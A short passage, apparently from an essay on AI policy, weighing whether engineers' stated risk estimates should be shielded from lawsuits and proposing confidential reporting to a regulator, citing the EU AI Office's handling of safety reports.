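Legislators could extend such protection to risk estimates, so that no plaintiff could use an engineer's stated risk estimate of 15% against her or her employer. But courts would then lose some of the best evidence of recklessness. As a compromise, legislators could let companies and their staff give estimates confidentially to a regulator with the power to stop a project. Europe has part of this arrangement, since the AI Office receives the companies' full safety reports in confidence and the public sees only summaries.
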